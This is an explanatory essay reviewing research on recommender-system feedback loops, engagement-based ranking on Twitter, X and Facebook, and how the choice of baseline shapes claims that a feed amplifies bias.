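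The simulation changed the data about women without changing anyone's taste, as the researchers stress. However, a recommender that relied on the altered profiles would serve women's actual tastes less well. Profile length may also explain part of the difference. Women began with an average of 144 ratings and men with 174, so adding the same number of films shifts a typical woman's profile further. The simulated users also chose films by their position in the list, regardless of whether they would like them. A real woman who kept skipping films that didn't interest her would slow the drift.

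### When tastes follow the feed

In a second group of models, users' tastes can change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. It defines a "filter bubble" as a system serving a limited selection, and an "echo chamber" as a user's interest in something growing or shrinking through repeated exposure. It calls an interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it began.

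Their simplest version follows a user's interest in a single item:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Here b is a constant push and k describes how current interest affects its own growth. If k is 0.1 and b is zero, interest grows by 10% at each showing and doubles in a little over seven showings. If k is −0.1, interest settles at a fixed level, because something like boredom limits the user's enthusiasm even though they may enjoy the item. Whether interest keeps growing therefore depends on a psychological fact about the user, which the researchers did not measure. They concluded that a recommender can speed up or slow down degeneration, but that the way the user's own interest changes determines whether it happens. They cite the 2015 Facebook study of cross-cutting news in support, and their position is closer to that of the defenders of user choice than their paper's title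 suggests.

They then simulated a user who was offered five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each click changed the user's interest in that item by a fixed amount, at most 0.01, and each skip changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For an item where a click raised interest by the full 0.01, 100 more clicks than skips would raise the chance of a click from 50% to 73%, and 300 more clicks than skips would raise it to 95%.

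Four of the five recommenders in the test quickly narrowed to five items. In this model, better prediction made the user's interests change faster. They changed fastest under a recommender that knew which items would reinforce themselves most, followed by one that knew the user's current interests perfectly. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn those interests, changed them more slowly. Even random recommendations changed them, though very slowly.

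Adding slight noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge also made interests degenerate faster, because the noise helped it find, by chance, items that the user would come to like even more. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the degeneration.

The best remedy was to keep exploring while the catalogue grew at least in proportion to time, so that no item had to be shown an unlimited number of times. New items alone were not enough, because both recommenders with perfect knowledge kept recommending the same items however fast the catalogue grew. This matters for video and news platforms, which constantly receive new material but don't necessarily show much of it to any one user.

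In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook objected that Jiang and colleagues had treated items as unrelated. A real recommender that learns someone likes one cooking video will offer others. The new model used matrix factorisation, so a response to one item changed the predictions for similar ones, and it gave higher-scoring items a higher chance of appearing.

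The central assumption is that users lean slightly further in whatever direction the recommender predicts. If the predicted chance that a user will like a video is above 50%, the true chance is slightly higher than predicted, and if it is below 50%, the true chance is lower. The difference is largest for moderate preferences and shrinks for strong ones.

The researchers then looked for a stable fixed point, a state in which the recommender's model of the user stops changing and to which it returns after a small disturbance. They proved that none exists if the items are varied enough. The only fixed point is the state in which the user has no preferences, and even the slightest preference moves the system away from it. In simulations, the user's chance of liking any given item moved towards either 0 or 1.

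The assumed drift is not always mild, although *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), the company's plain-language account, describes it that way. Several of the main simulations set the user's sensitivity at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at that setting the paper's formula turns a predicted 67% chance of liking a video into a true chance of 83%. The proof holds for any sensitivity above zero, but the change is much slower at low values. The result also follows rather directly from the assumption, because the user's taste is always a step ahead of the recommender's estimate and each correction leaves another gap to close. If users tended to tire of what they saw, the estimate would shrink.

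The model is more informative about rare material. The researchers made between 0.1% and 1% of the items "problematic" and gave the simulated user tastes that matched them. The chance of recommending such items rose over time at every level of scarcity. Removing most of the problematic items from the catalogue did not stop this rise, because the user's responses to similar ordinary items still led the recommender towards those that remained. Making the recommender update its estimate of the user's tastes more slowly did reduce the narrowing.

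Facebook also ran an experiment on people for whom videos with borderline nudity made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. It cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their original value for about 37,000 of these people and changed nothing for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos than the control group, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. The recommender had evidently been showing these people more borderline videos than was best even for their engagement. The experiment doesn't establish that a feedback loop was the reason, since a recommender that overestimated their interest in these videos from the start could have produced the same result.

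### One set of songs, eight hit parades

Some of the best evidence from human participants comes from *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. In each of two successive experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

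The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Every world started with no downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. If popularity simply reflected taste, mostly the same songs should have become hits in each world.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds where people could influence one another than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Quality still mattered, since the songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in these worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues concluded that when people influence one another, "markets do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences".

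In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order, so the download counts alone produced the effect. In the second, the songs in each world were listed from most to least downloaded. This is about the simplest recommender possible, and each ranking depended on how visitors had responded to earlier ones. Inequality and unpredictability both rose further. Position probably mattered a lot, because the typical visitor listened to only one song and downloaded none.

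The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. Women and girls made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second, and the page layout also changed. Neither experiment personalised what people saw, and many feeds show popularity counts less prominently. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

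In the comedy example, the better-liked kind always wins, but this result adds a role for chance. When many items have similar appeal and few people have responded so far, one item can gain an early lead by chance, and the loop can preserve it. Chen and colleagues describe a related pattern in their survey of recommender bias. People who follow the majority make the data more lopsided, which gives later users a stronger majority to follow.

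### Corrections over fifty rounds

A single adjustment may not achieve much if a feedback loop can rebuild a bias after engineers remove it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) makes this argument using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A thermostat has to keep responding because the room keeps losing heat. Similarly, the paper argues, a recommender should pursue fairness over a long period instead of enforcing it at one moment. The paper adds that fairness may reduce engagement at first and still improve the platform's performance later, for instance by keeping new creators from leaving.

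Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested whether corrections for bias last. They ran eight personalised algorithms and a popularity list for 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In each round, every simulated user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and gave it a favourable rating. The researchers then retrained the algorithms on the enlarged data.

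Some rise in popularity was inevitable because every round added ratings. On MovieLens 1M, random recommendations would have given the average film about two more ratings per round. The popularity of the items the algorithms recommended rose much faster. Nearly all the algorithms also concentrated on fewer items over time. The simulated users had no preferences among the 30 items, so this concentration came from the algorithms and the original data.

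The researchers then tried two ways of reordering the recommendations before users saw them. One, called xQuAD, promotes less popular items. The other calibrates for popularity, so someone who has mostly chosen obscure films gets mostly obscure films. On MovieLens 1M, both methods reduced popularity bias through all 50 rounds, most clearly at weights of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Epinions, a product dataset with far fewer ratings per item, the benefit was sometimes small.

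"Lasting" has a limited meaning here. The software reordered the list in every round, so the simulation shows that the correction keeps working while it stays in place, but not what would happen if a company switched it off. Holzleitner and colleagues also cite a less encouraging simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of sites that suggest professional contacts. In that simulation, fairness measures helped overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

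Other recent models add creators, who adjust what they make to whoever is watching. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026), a recommender that always matched users with the creators closest to their opinions caused the creators to cluster. A second recommender also took account of the people who influence each user through a social network. The wider the circle it considered, the fewer clusters formed, but the less satisfied users were. The model defines satisfaction as closeness to the user's own opinion, so showing users anything else was bound to reduce it.

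### Are the simulated users too simple?

The main objection to this research is that its simulated users behave little like real people. Mansoury and colleagues have users choose by position in a list, and Holzleitner and colleagues have them choose at random. Chaney and colleagues gave their users tastes that guide their choices, but made them pick exactly one item in every round. None of these users can become dissatisfied with a service and leave. In models where tastes do change, the modellers decided in advance how exposure would change them, and a different assumption could produce stable tastes instead of runaway feedback.

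Researchers in the field share some of these worries. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) criticises simulation studies for using widely differing approaches and explaining their methods poorly, which makes the results hard to interpret, generalise or repeat. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), itself a study of feedback loops, acknowledges that modelling choices strongly affect the outcome. The findings also sometimes differ. Chaney and colleagues found that users gained nothing from the extra homogenisation. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues, as summarised by Holzleitner and colleagues, found that people who relied more on recommendations consumed a less diverse selection but got more relevant items.

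Modellers reply that simple simulated users can be an advantage. On a real platform, the users, the catalogue and the software all change at once. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues that a simulation lets researchers change one of them and hold the rest constant. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) adds that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and often unnecessary. Engineers can test extreme cases with artificial users that don't behave realistically, much as carmakers use crash dummies.

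This is a good defence of some conclusions. A simulation can show that a loop is able to enlarge a bias without any change in taste, and which of two algorithms does so faster under the same conditions. But it can't show how large the effect is on YouTube or Spotify, and Holzleitner and colleagues accept that the patterns they found may be stronger or weaker in practice. The "98%" in the comedy example likewise follows from the rules of that example, and a real platform that explores, corrects for exposure or has restless users could end up far below it.

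Some researchers are now trying to make simulated users more lifelike. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) replaces the usual formulas with agents based on large language models, each with a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what it has seen. These agents can simulate losing interest or changing their minds in ways that nobody programmed directly. To find out whether they do so at the same rate as people, researchers would have to compare them with records from live services.

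## The case that recommenders mistake engagement for preference

A feed can match a user's behaviour exactly and still be one the user would rather not have. Someone who sees an infuriating post may reply, argue for ten minutes and then wish they had never seen it. A recommender that learns from the reply will look for similar posts, and its prediction that the person will reply again may well be right. Critics of engagement ranking object to what platforms train the software to predict, so better predictions would not satisfy them.

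Critics can accept that engagement is some evidence of preference, since people mostly click "like" on posts because they enjoy them. The problem arises when a formula adds together actions that express approval and actions that don't.

### What a reply was worth

Twitter published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023 and released the weights for its scoring formula separately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. Like X's current formula, it was a weighted sum of predicted actions. After an early update, the weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports a weight of 75 for a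 reply that the post's author responded to.

With only likes and ordinary replies, the formula is

score = 0.5 × chance of a like + 13.5 × chance of a reply

Here are two invented posts, one that a user would enjoy and one that would make the same user angry.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable post | 10% | 0.5% | 0.050 + 0.068 = 0.12 |
| Infuriating post | 1% | 3% | 0.005 + 0.405 = 0.41 |

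The user is ten times as likely to like the first post, but the second scores about three and a half times as high and appears above it, even if both predictions are perfectly accurate.

Replies are much rarer than likes, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. A reply's larger weight therefore doesn't mean Twitter thought it 27 times as valuable as a like. The example also leaves out negative predictions. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Knight Institute's analysis, was pleased that Twitter heavily weighted the chance that a user would reject a post, for example by marking it "not interested". In the August 2026 code, the weight for reporting a post is −234, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score. Reporting infuriating posts can therefore push similar ones down a user's feed, but arguing with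 them without reporting them pushes similar ones up.

The weights also change often. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the CSMaP research centre at New York University, relayed an early reading of the 2023 file in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. An update then halved that value. By August 2026 the ordinary weight for a reply had fallen to 5. With that weight, the two posts would score 0.075 and 0.155, so the infuriating one would still rank first, but by a smaller margin.

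Passive behaviour is even harder to interpret than replies. Narayanan thought it was a good sign that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently ignored whether people paused over a post, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. But the August 2026 code gives a small positive weight to a user's predicted viewing time for a post.

### Impulse and reflection

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2024). They borrowed psychology's distinction between "System 1", which is fast and impulsive, and "System 2", which is slow and deliberate. In their model, each person has both systems, and their preferences can differ. System 1 may keep the person watching after System 2 would have stopped, but the platform observes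 only how much the person watches.

Suppose a woman watches a video app for ten minutes each evening. On reflection, she values each minute at 3 points, and she would value a minute of reading at 2. The platform then tries two changes. One adds more videos that she values as highly as the old ones. The other adds clips that she finds hard to stop watching but values at only 1 point a minute.

| | Minutes watched | Value per minute | Gain or loss compared with reading |
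|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 3 | +10 |
| More good videos | 30 | 3 | +30 |
| Compulsive clips | 30 | 1 | −30 |

Both changes triple her viewing, so the platform has no reason, based on its log, to prefer one to the other. But the first makes her evening better, while the second makes it worse than if she had never opened the app. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan stress that this can happen even to a platform that wants only to make its users happy, if engagement is all it can observe. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on the kind of content that produced it.

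This answers part of the argument from revealed preference, which holds that the woman must value the clips more than reading because she gives up her evening to watch them. In the model, System 1 made that decision. But the argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often people on real platforms resemble the woman in the last row.

When people return to a platform may be a better indication of what they want than how many minutes they watch. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, mention a method by Agarwal and colleagues that uses these return visits. Someone who regrets tonight's clips may not open the app tomorrow, and that decision is likely to be more deliberate than whether to watch one more clip. Return visits are still an imperfect measure, since people also return out of habit.

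### What 806 Twitter users said about their feeds

To find out whether engagement and preference diverge, researchers have to ask people about particular posts, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did in the final version of the same paper. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who took part up to four times each and provided 1,730 sets of responses. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while covering the screen so the person couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. On average, between two and three posts appeared in both sets.

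Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each one, they rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how it made them feel. If a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

The study is unusual for asking that last question. A comparison with the newest posts accounts for whom people follow, but it can't show that ranking goes against their wishes. Someone who follows a comedian might want only the angriest jokes and have no way to ask for them, and a ranking that picked out those jokes would serve that person well.

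Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts. Of the political posts it selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed, according to an earlier version of the paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Across all posts, expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed. A standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds typically differed between users. The difference looks smaller on the original scale of 0 (not angry at all) to 4 (extremely angry), where the average rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Both averages were low because most posts in either feed were not angry.

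Reading the ranked posts made people feel somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but happier too. The researchers had expected ranked posts to leave people happier and less upset, because they assumed Twitter had tuned its ranking to bring people back. Instead, the ranking seems to have favored posts that provoke stronger feelings, both positive and negative.

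On a scale from −1 (did not want such posts) to 1 (did want them), people rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall than the newest ones, with averages of 0.53 and 0.51. They rated the ranked political posts lower than the newest political posts, with averages of 0.47 and 0.52. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend considerably more time on the site. If time spent were a good guide to preference, the ranked posts should have scored higher by a wider margin.

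This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for political posts, but much weaker evidence that ranking fails users in general, since participants slightly preferred the posts it chose overall. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in a large national survey, and participants had to rate about twenty posts in half an hour. The researchers repeated the analysis using GPT-4's ratings of anger, political lean and hostility and got similar results, so the participants' politics probably don't explain the findings about content.

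### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored the roughly twenty posts each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores.

| | Newest first | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Happiness felt by readers (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
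| Partisanship of posts (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Wanted posts like these (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The last row was bound to improve because the researchers sorted the posts by that answer. In the other three rows, ranking by what people said they wanted removed most of the extra anger and partisanship that Twitter's ranking had added, even though no one had set the software to avoid politics or anger.

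The stated-preference feed also had a drawback. Of the three feeds, it had the lowest share of political posts from the reader's opponents and the highest share from the reader's own side. Twitter's ranking had raised the opponents' share from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%. The stated-preference feed was less hostile mainly because it dropped posts that attacked the reader's side. About a third of political posts attacked the reader's opponents under both Twitter's ranking (34%) and stated preference (33%), so readers apparently didn't much mind hostility toward their opponents. The stated-preference feed also didn't significantly improve how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

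The researchers largely solved this problem by subtracting half a point from any post that was hostile to the other side. Posts that readers wanted still ranked above posts they were indifferent to, so the penalty only changed the order of posts that readers had rated the same. Readers got just as much of what they wanted, and the share of political posts that attacked the other side fell to 17%.

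These results come from a pool of about twenty posts, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. With thousands of candidates, a platform might find polite posts from the other side that people would be glad to read, or enough agreeable posts to fill the whole feed. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion on impulse but, on reflection, wish they didn't, whereas many seem content to favour their own party.

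### Values, likes and arguments

Another way to find out what people want is to ask what they care about in life. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Psychologists have tested the theory's 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure, in many cultures.

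A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model trained by the researchers on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

Posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society were more likely to get through, while posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people were less likely to. The researchers compared these results with each person's own ranking of values, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

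| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values they thought it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, but X's ranking then favoured posts that matched them less well. Across both parties, the correlation between participants' values and the values the ranking amplified was −0.15, which is too weak to say that X showed people the opposite of what they believed. Both groups thought the ranking was closer to their values than it was. In a second study, the correlation was similar for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is well established only for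 Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues base their explanation on the bottom half of the table, where likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well but replies didn't. For Democrats, replies were slightly at odds with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Twitter's published weights counted a predicted reply for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The researchers suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and the software learns that such posts get replies from them and shows them more. Irritation would then drive a feedback loop of the kind described in the previous section.

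The account is plausible, but the evidence on replies is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people in a single day. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65, split between two parties. The researchers say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Epstein also told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X could simply have more right-wing content, which would give Democrats more to disagree with. Across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies tended to express values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats', which fits that possibility.

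Some accounts of the study claimed more than its results support. Stanford HAI wrote that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. The table suggests otherwise for likes and reposts, which made up the great majority of interactions. The researchers attribute the problem to a small minority of actions and the weight X gave them.

### X changes the reply predictor

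When the study appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies, but wrote that this was "no longer true". He said the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that make people angry enough to respond). 404 Media quotes him as saying X had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". In July the company gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level.

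Bier's statement is in some ways better evidence for the researchers' explanation than their own data on replies. X can run experiments on its ranking, and Bier, who is one of the people responsible for that ranking, said that angry replies had the effect the researchers suspected. The statement doesn't contradict their findings, which come from 2024.

"15x" is a confusing description of the change. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the published code adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 when the user and the author of an original post follow each other. This makes the weight 20, four times the usual one. Suppose the enjoyable post in the earlier example comes from a mutual follower and the infuriating one from a stranger. The enjoyable post now scores 0.15. The infuriating one scores 0.155, but X reduces the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter, which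 lowers it to 0.12 and puts the enjoyable post ahead.

But if the friend had written the infuriating post, it would score 0.61. The change makes people more likely to argue with their friends than with strangers. That may well be an improvement, but the formula still does not distinguish an angry reply from a warm one.

X has not published data to support the claimed tenfold reduction. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)* quotes a July news report in which Bier said the algorithm had been "missing" data about accounts that follow each other, without explaining how this had happened. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a user who tested one feed found that followed accounts supplied 37% of its first 300 items after the change, up from 27% before. This fits Bier's description of the change, but it comes from a single account and does not directly measure anger.

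### What Facebook's researchers told Facebook

Facebook had faced a similar problem several years earlier. In May 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal presentation from 2018 that contained the sentence "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." It also reported that executives had weakened or blocked several proposed remedies. Facebook replied that the newspaper had relied on a few projects the company had decided against and ignored the many things it had done to reduce polarisation, such as prioritising posts from friends and family.

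In September 2021 the same newspaper described documents about that priority. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", with one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Staff later warned that political parties and publishers were making their posts more outrageous because outrage drew comments. Facebook's spokesman answered that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing long before the company existed.

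That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower warning from its staff that the scoring rewarded divisive posts. Leaked documents are also limited as evidence, because journalists chose which ones to report, and a memo from one worried team may not be the considered view of the company's researchers.

One of the leaks did include the results of a change. In October 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook had for a time counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry face to zero. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before. The experiment with borderline nudity in the previous section had a similar result: interactions held up or rose when people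 saw less of what they had been clicking on. In both cases, the company had been giving weight to a signal that did not serve even its own commercial interest very well.

### Feeds built from declared values

If engagement is a poor guide, a platform could ask people for their priorities and rank posts by those. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tries this on X. A language model labels each post with the Schwartz values it expresses. Users set a weight for how much they want to see of each value, and the software uses the labels and weights to sort their feed. A user who gives caring a high weight and dominance a negative one will find posts about helping a neighbour near the top and boasts about power near the bottom.

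In one experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In another, with 250 people, participants set the weights with on-screen controls and watched their feeds change. Participants then saw the re-ranked feed and X's original order, without labels, and had to identify each. They could tell the two apart, but it became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

The new feeds ordered posts very differently from the old ones. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders (Kendall's tau) was 0.06. A given pair of posts had about a 53% chance of appearing in the same order in both, barely better than chance. This shows that X's ranking was not already close to what people had asked for. But a feed in random order would also differ this much from X's, so the low correlation alone is no evidence that the new order was better. The test measured whether people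 recognised their values in a feed, not whether they would enjoy it after a month.

Platforms already make some use of what users tell them. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can make people more likely to keep using the service. The main difficulty is a shortage of survey data. A user may make hundreds of small responses in an evening but answer one survey question a month, so predictions of survey answers are less reliable and engagement still dominates the ranking score. Companies that sell advertising also have a reason to avoid any change that reduces the time people spend on the service.

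That conflict may be smaller than it looks. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved posts hostile to the other party further down people's Twitter feeds. Participants liked and shared posts as much as before.

### Can people say what they want?

Economists have traditionally distrusted surveys for good reasons. People may give the answer that makes them look thoughtful, or the one they think the researcher wants, and what they say often fails to predict what they do. A man who says in a survey that he wants less celebrity gossip may be describing the person he would like to be. If a platform showed him less of it, he might find the new feed dull and leave.

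The studies also asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked about particular posts, which is close to the decision a recommender makes. Epstein and colleagues asked about people's values in general, which is less direct evidence of what they want in a feed. A nurse who puts caring first may use X mainly to follow football, and a feed full of football would suit her very well even though it matched her values poorly. The Epstein study is therefore better evidence that the ranking departs from people's values than that it departs from what they want from X.

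Some angry replies are also deliberate. A doctor who corrects a false claim about vaccines may regard that as the most worthwhile thing she does online, and may want to see more such claims so she can answer them. Neither her reply nor a low correlation with her values would show that. Someone would have to ask her about the post, as Milli and colleagues did with their participants.

People might also use the controls to shut out everyone they disagree with. In his interview with 404 Media, Epstein called feeds in which everything agrees with the user's values "a very scary and dark reality", though he guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views. There is some evidence for this worry, at least in politics, since the feed that the 806 Twitter users said they wanted had fewer posts from their opponents than the one Twitter gave them. A platform could correct for this with a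 rule like the half-point penalty for hostility, or by reserving some places for the other side. But it would then be ranking partly by its own view of what is good for people, and could no longer defend the result by saying that users had chosen it.

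## The case that the answer depends on the baseline

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users felt happier reading the ranked posts than the newest ones, but happier still reading the posts they said they wanted. Whether the ranking raised or lowered their happiness therefore depends on which of the other two feeds it is compared with. People who hold the fourth view of recommenders argue that the same is true of the whole dispute, and that nobody can say whether a recommender amplifies bias or reflects what users want without first specifying a baseline.

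### One feed, four ratios

Researchers usually measure amplification as a ratio:

amplification ratio = share of a kind of item in the ranked feed / its share under the baseline

A ratio above 1 means amplification, and one below 1 means dampening. Many studies report the difference from 1 as a percentage, so a ratio of 1.5 is reported as 50% amplification.

Suppose 30% of the posts in a user's feed are political.

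| Baseline | Political share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All posts on the service | 10% | 3 |
| Posts from accounts the user follows | 20% | 1.5 |
| The user's past clicks | 40% | 0.75 |
| What the user says they want | 15% | 2 |

The feed amplifies politics by three of these standards and reduces it by the other. It would be accurate for a critic to say that the platform triples the share of politics, and for the platform to reply that this user sees less politics than their clicks would predict.

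The choice of baseline matters less when several of them agree. If politics made up only 25% of the user's clicks, all four ratios would be above 1, and we could call this amplification without settling which baseline is best. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter before it became X, uses two baselines. It compares the accounts in people's ranked feeds with those in their chronological feeds, and then with the political mix of the accounts they followed. The main patterns from the first comparison held up in the second.

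### When "amplified" only means "shown"

People often say that a platform amplifies something without naming a baseline. In their review *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Jonathan Stray and colleagues examine one definition from research on extremism, which describes amplification as promoting extreme content "at the expense of more moderate viewpoints". But a feed has a limited number of places, so every post takes a place that another could have had. This definition therefore doesn't distinguish amplifying extreme content from showing it, because a platform meets the definition whenever it shows even one extreme post and could have shown something else.

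The review concludes that amplification is "not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems". Twitter is a partial exception because it began with a chronological feed, which is a plausible alternative to the ranked one. YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon have no such alternative. On YouTube, for example, hardly anyone would want to see every new upload in order of arrival.

The vagueness of "amplification" matters most in law. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, found that people also use the word when a user did not ask for an item or cannot tell why it appeared. A bill in the US Congress, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, took this approach by exempting feeds sorted in ways that a reasonable user would understand, such as by date, alphabetically, at random or by number of views. These sorting rules would produce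 very different feeds, and a rule can be easy to understand and still favour some items heavily. In the music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, sorting songs by downloads was associated with greater inequality between them.

In *Lecture II*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines amplification in a way that doesn't require choosing a rival ranking for comparison. He observes that even a noticeboard outside a village shop amplifies the people who pin notices to it, compared with having no board. He sets this passive kind of amplification aside and defines the active kind on a scale from zero to one. A post scores zero if the platform never selects it as a candidate for anyone's feed, and one if it is at the top of everyone's. But the scale measures how widely a platform distributes a post, so it can't show whether 30% politics is more than this user would otherwise have seen.

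Daphne Keller, a lawyer who used to work at Google, is less troubled by the definition. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), she accepts that the concept has unclear boundaries but thinks that people in the debate share a rough conventional meaning. That rough meaning is probably good enough for conversation, but it can't settle whether the feed in the table amplifies politics, because it fits all four rows.

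### The trouble with each baseline

The problem persists because there is no clearly neutral baseline that everyone could use. Each candidate has a defect, though some are worse than others.

The simplest baseline is the share of politics among all posts on the service, but spam distorts it. Suppose 100 of the service's 1,000 posts are political, and spammers add another 200 political ones. Politics rises from 10% of posts to 25%. If enough spam gets through to raise the feed from 30% politics to 40%, the ratio of the feed's share to the baseline falls from 3 to 1.6. The measured amplification has almost halved, even though the user sees more politics. The platform could remove the spam before counting, but Keller points out that it would then have to judge which activity is authentic. This is difficult because a real boycott or hashtag campaign can look much like a coordinated fake one.

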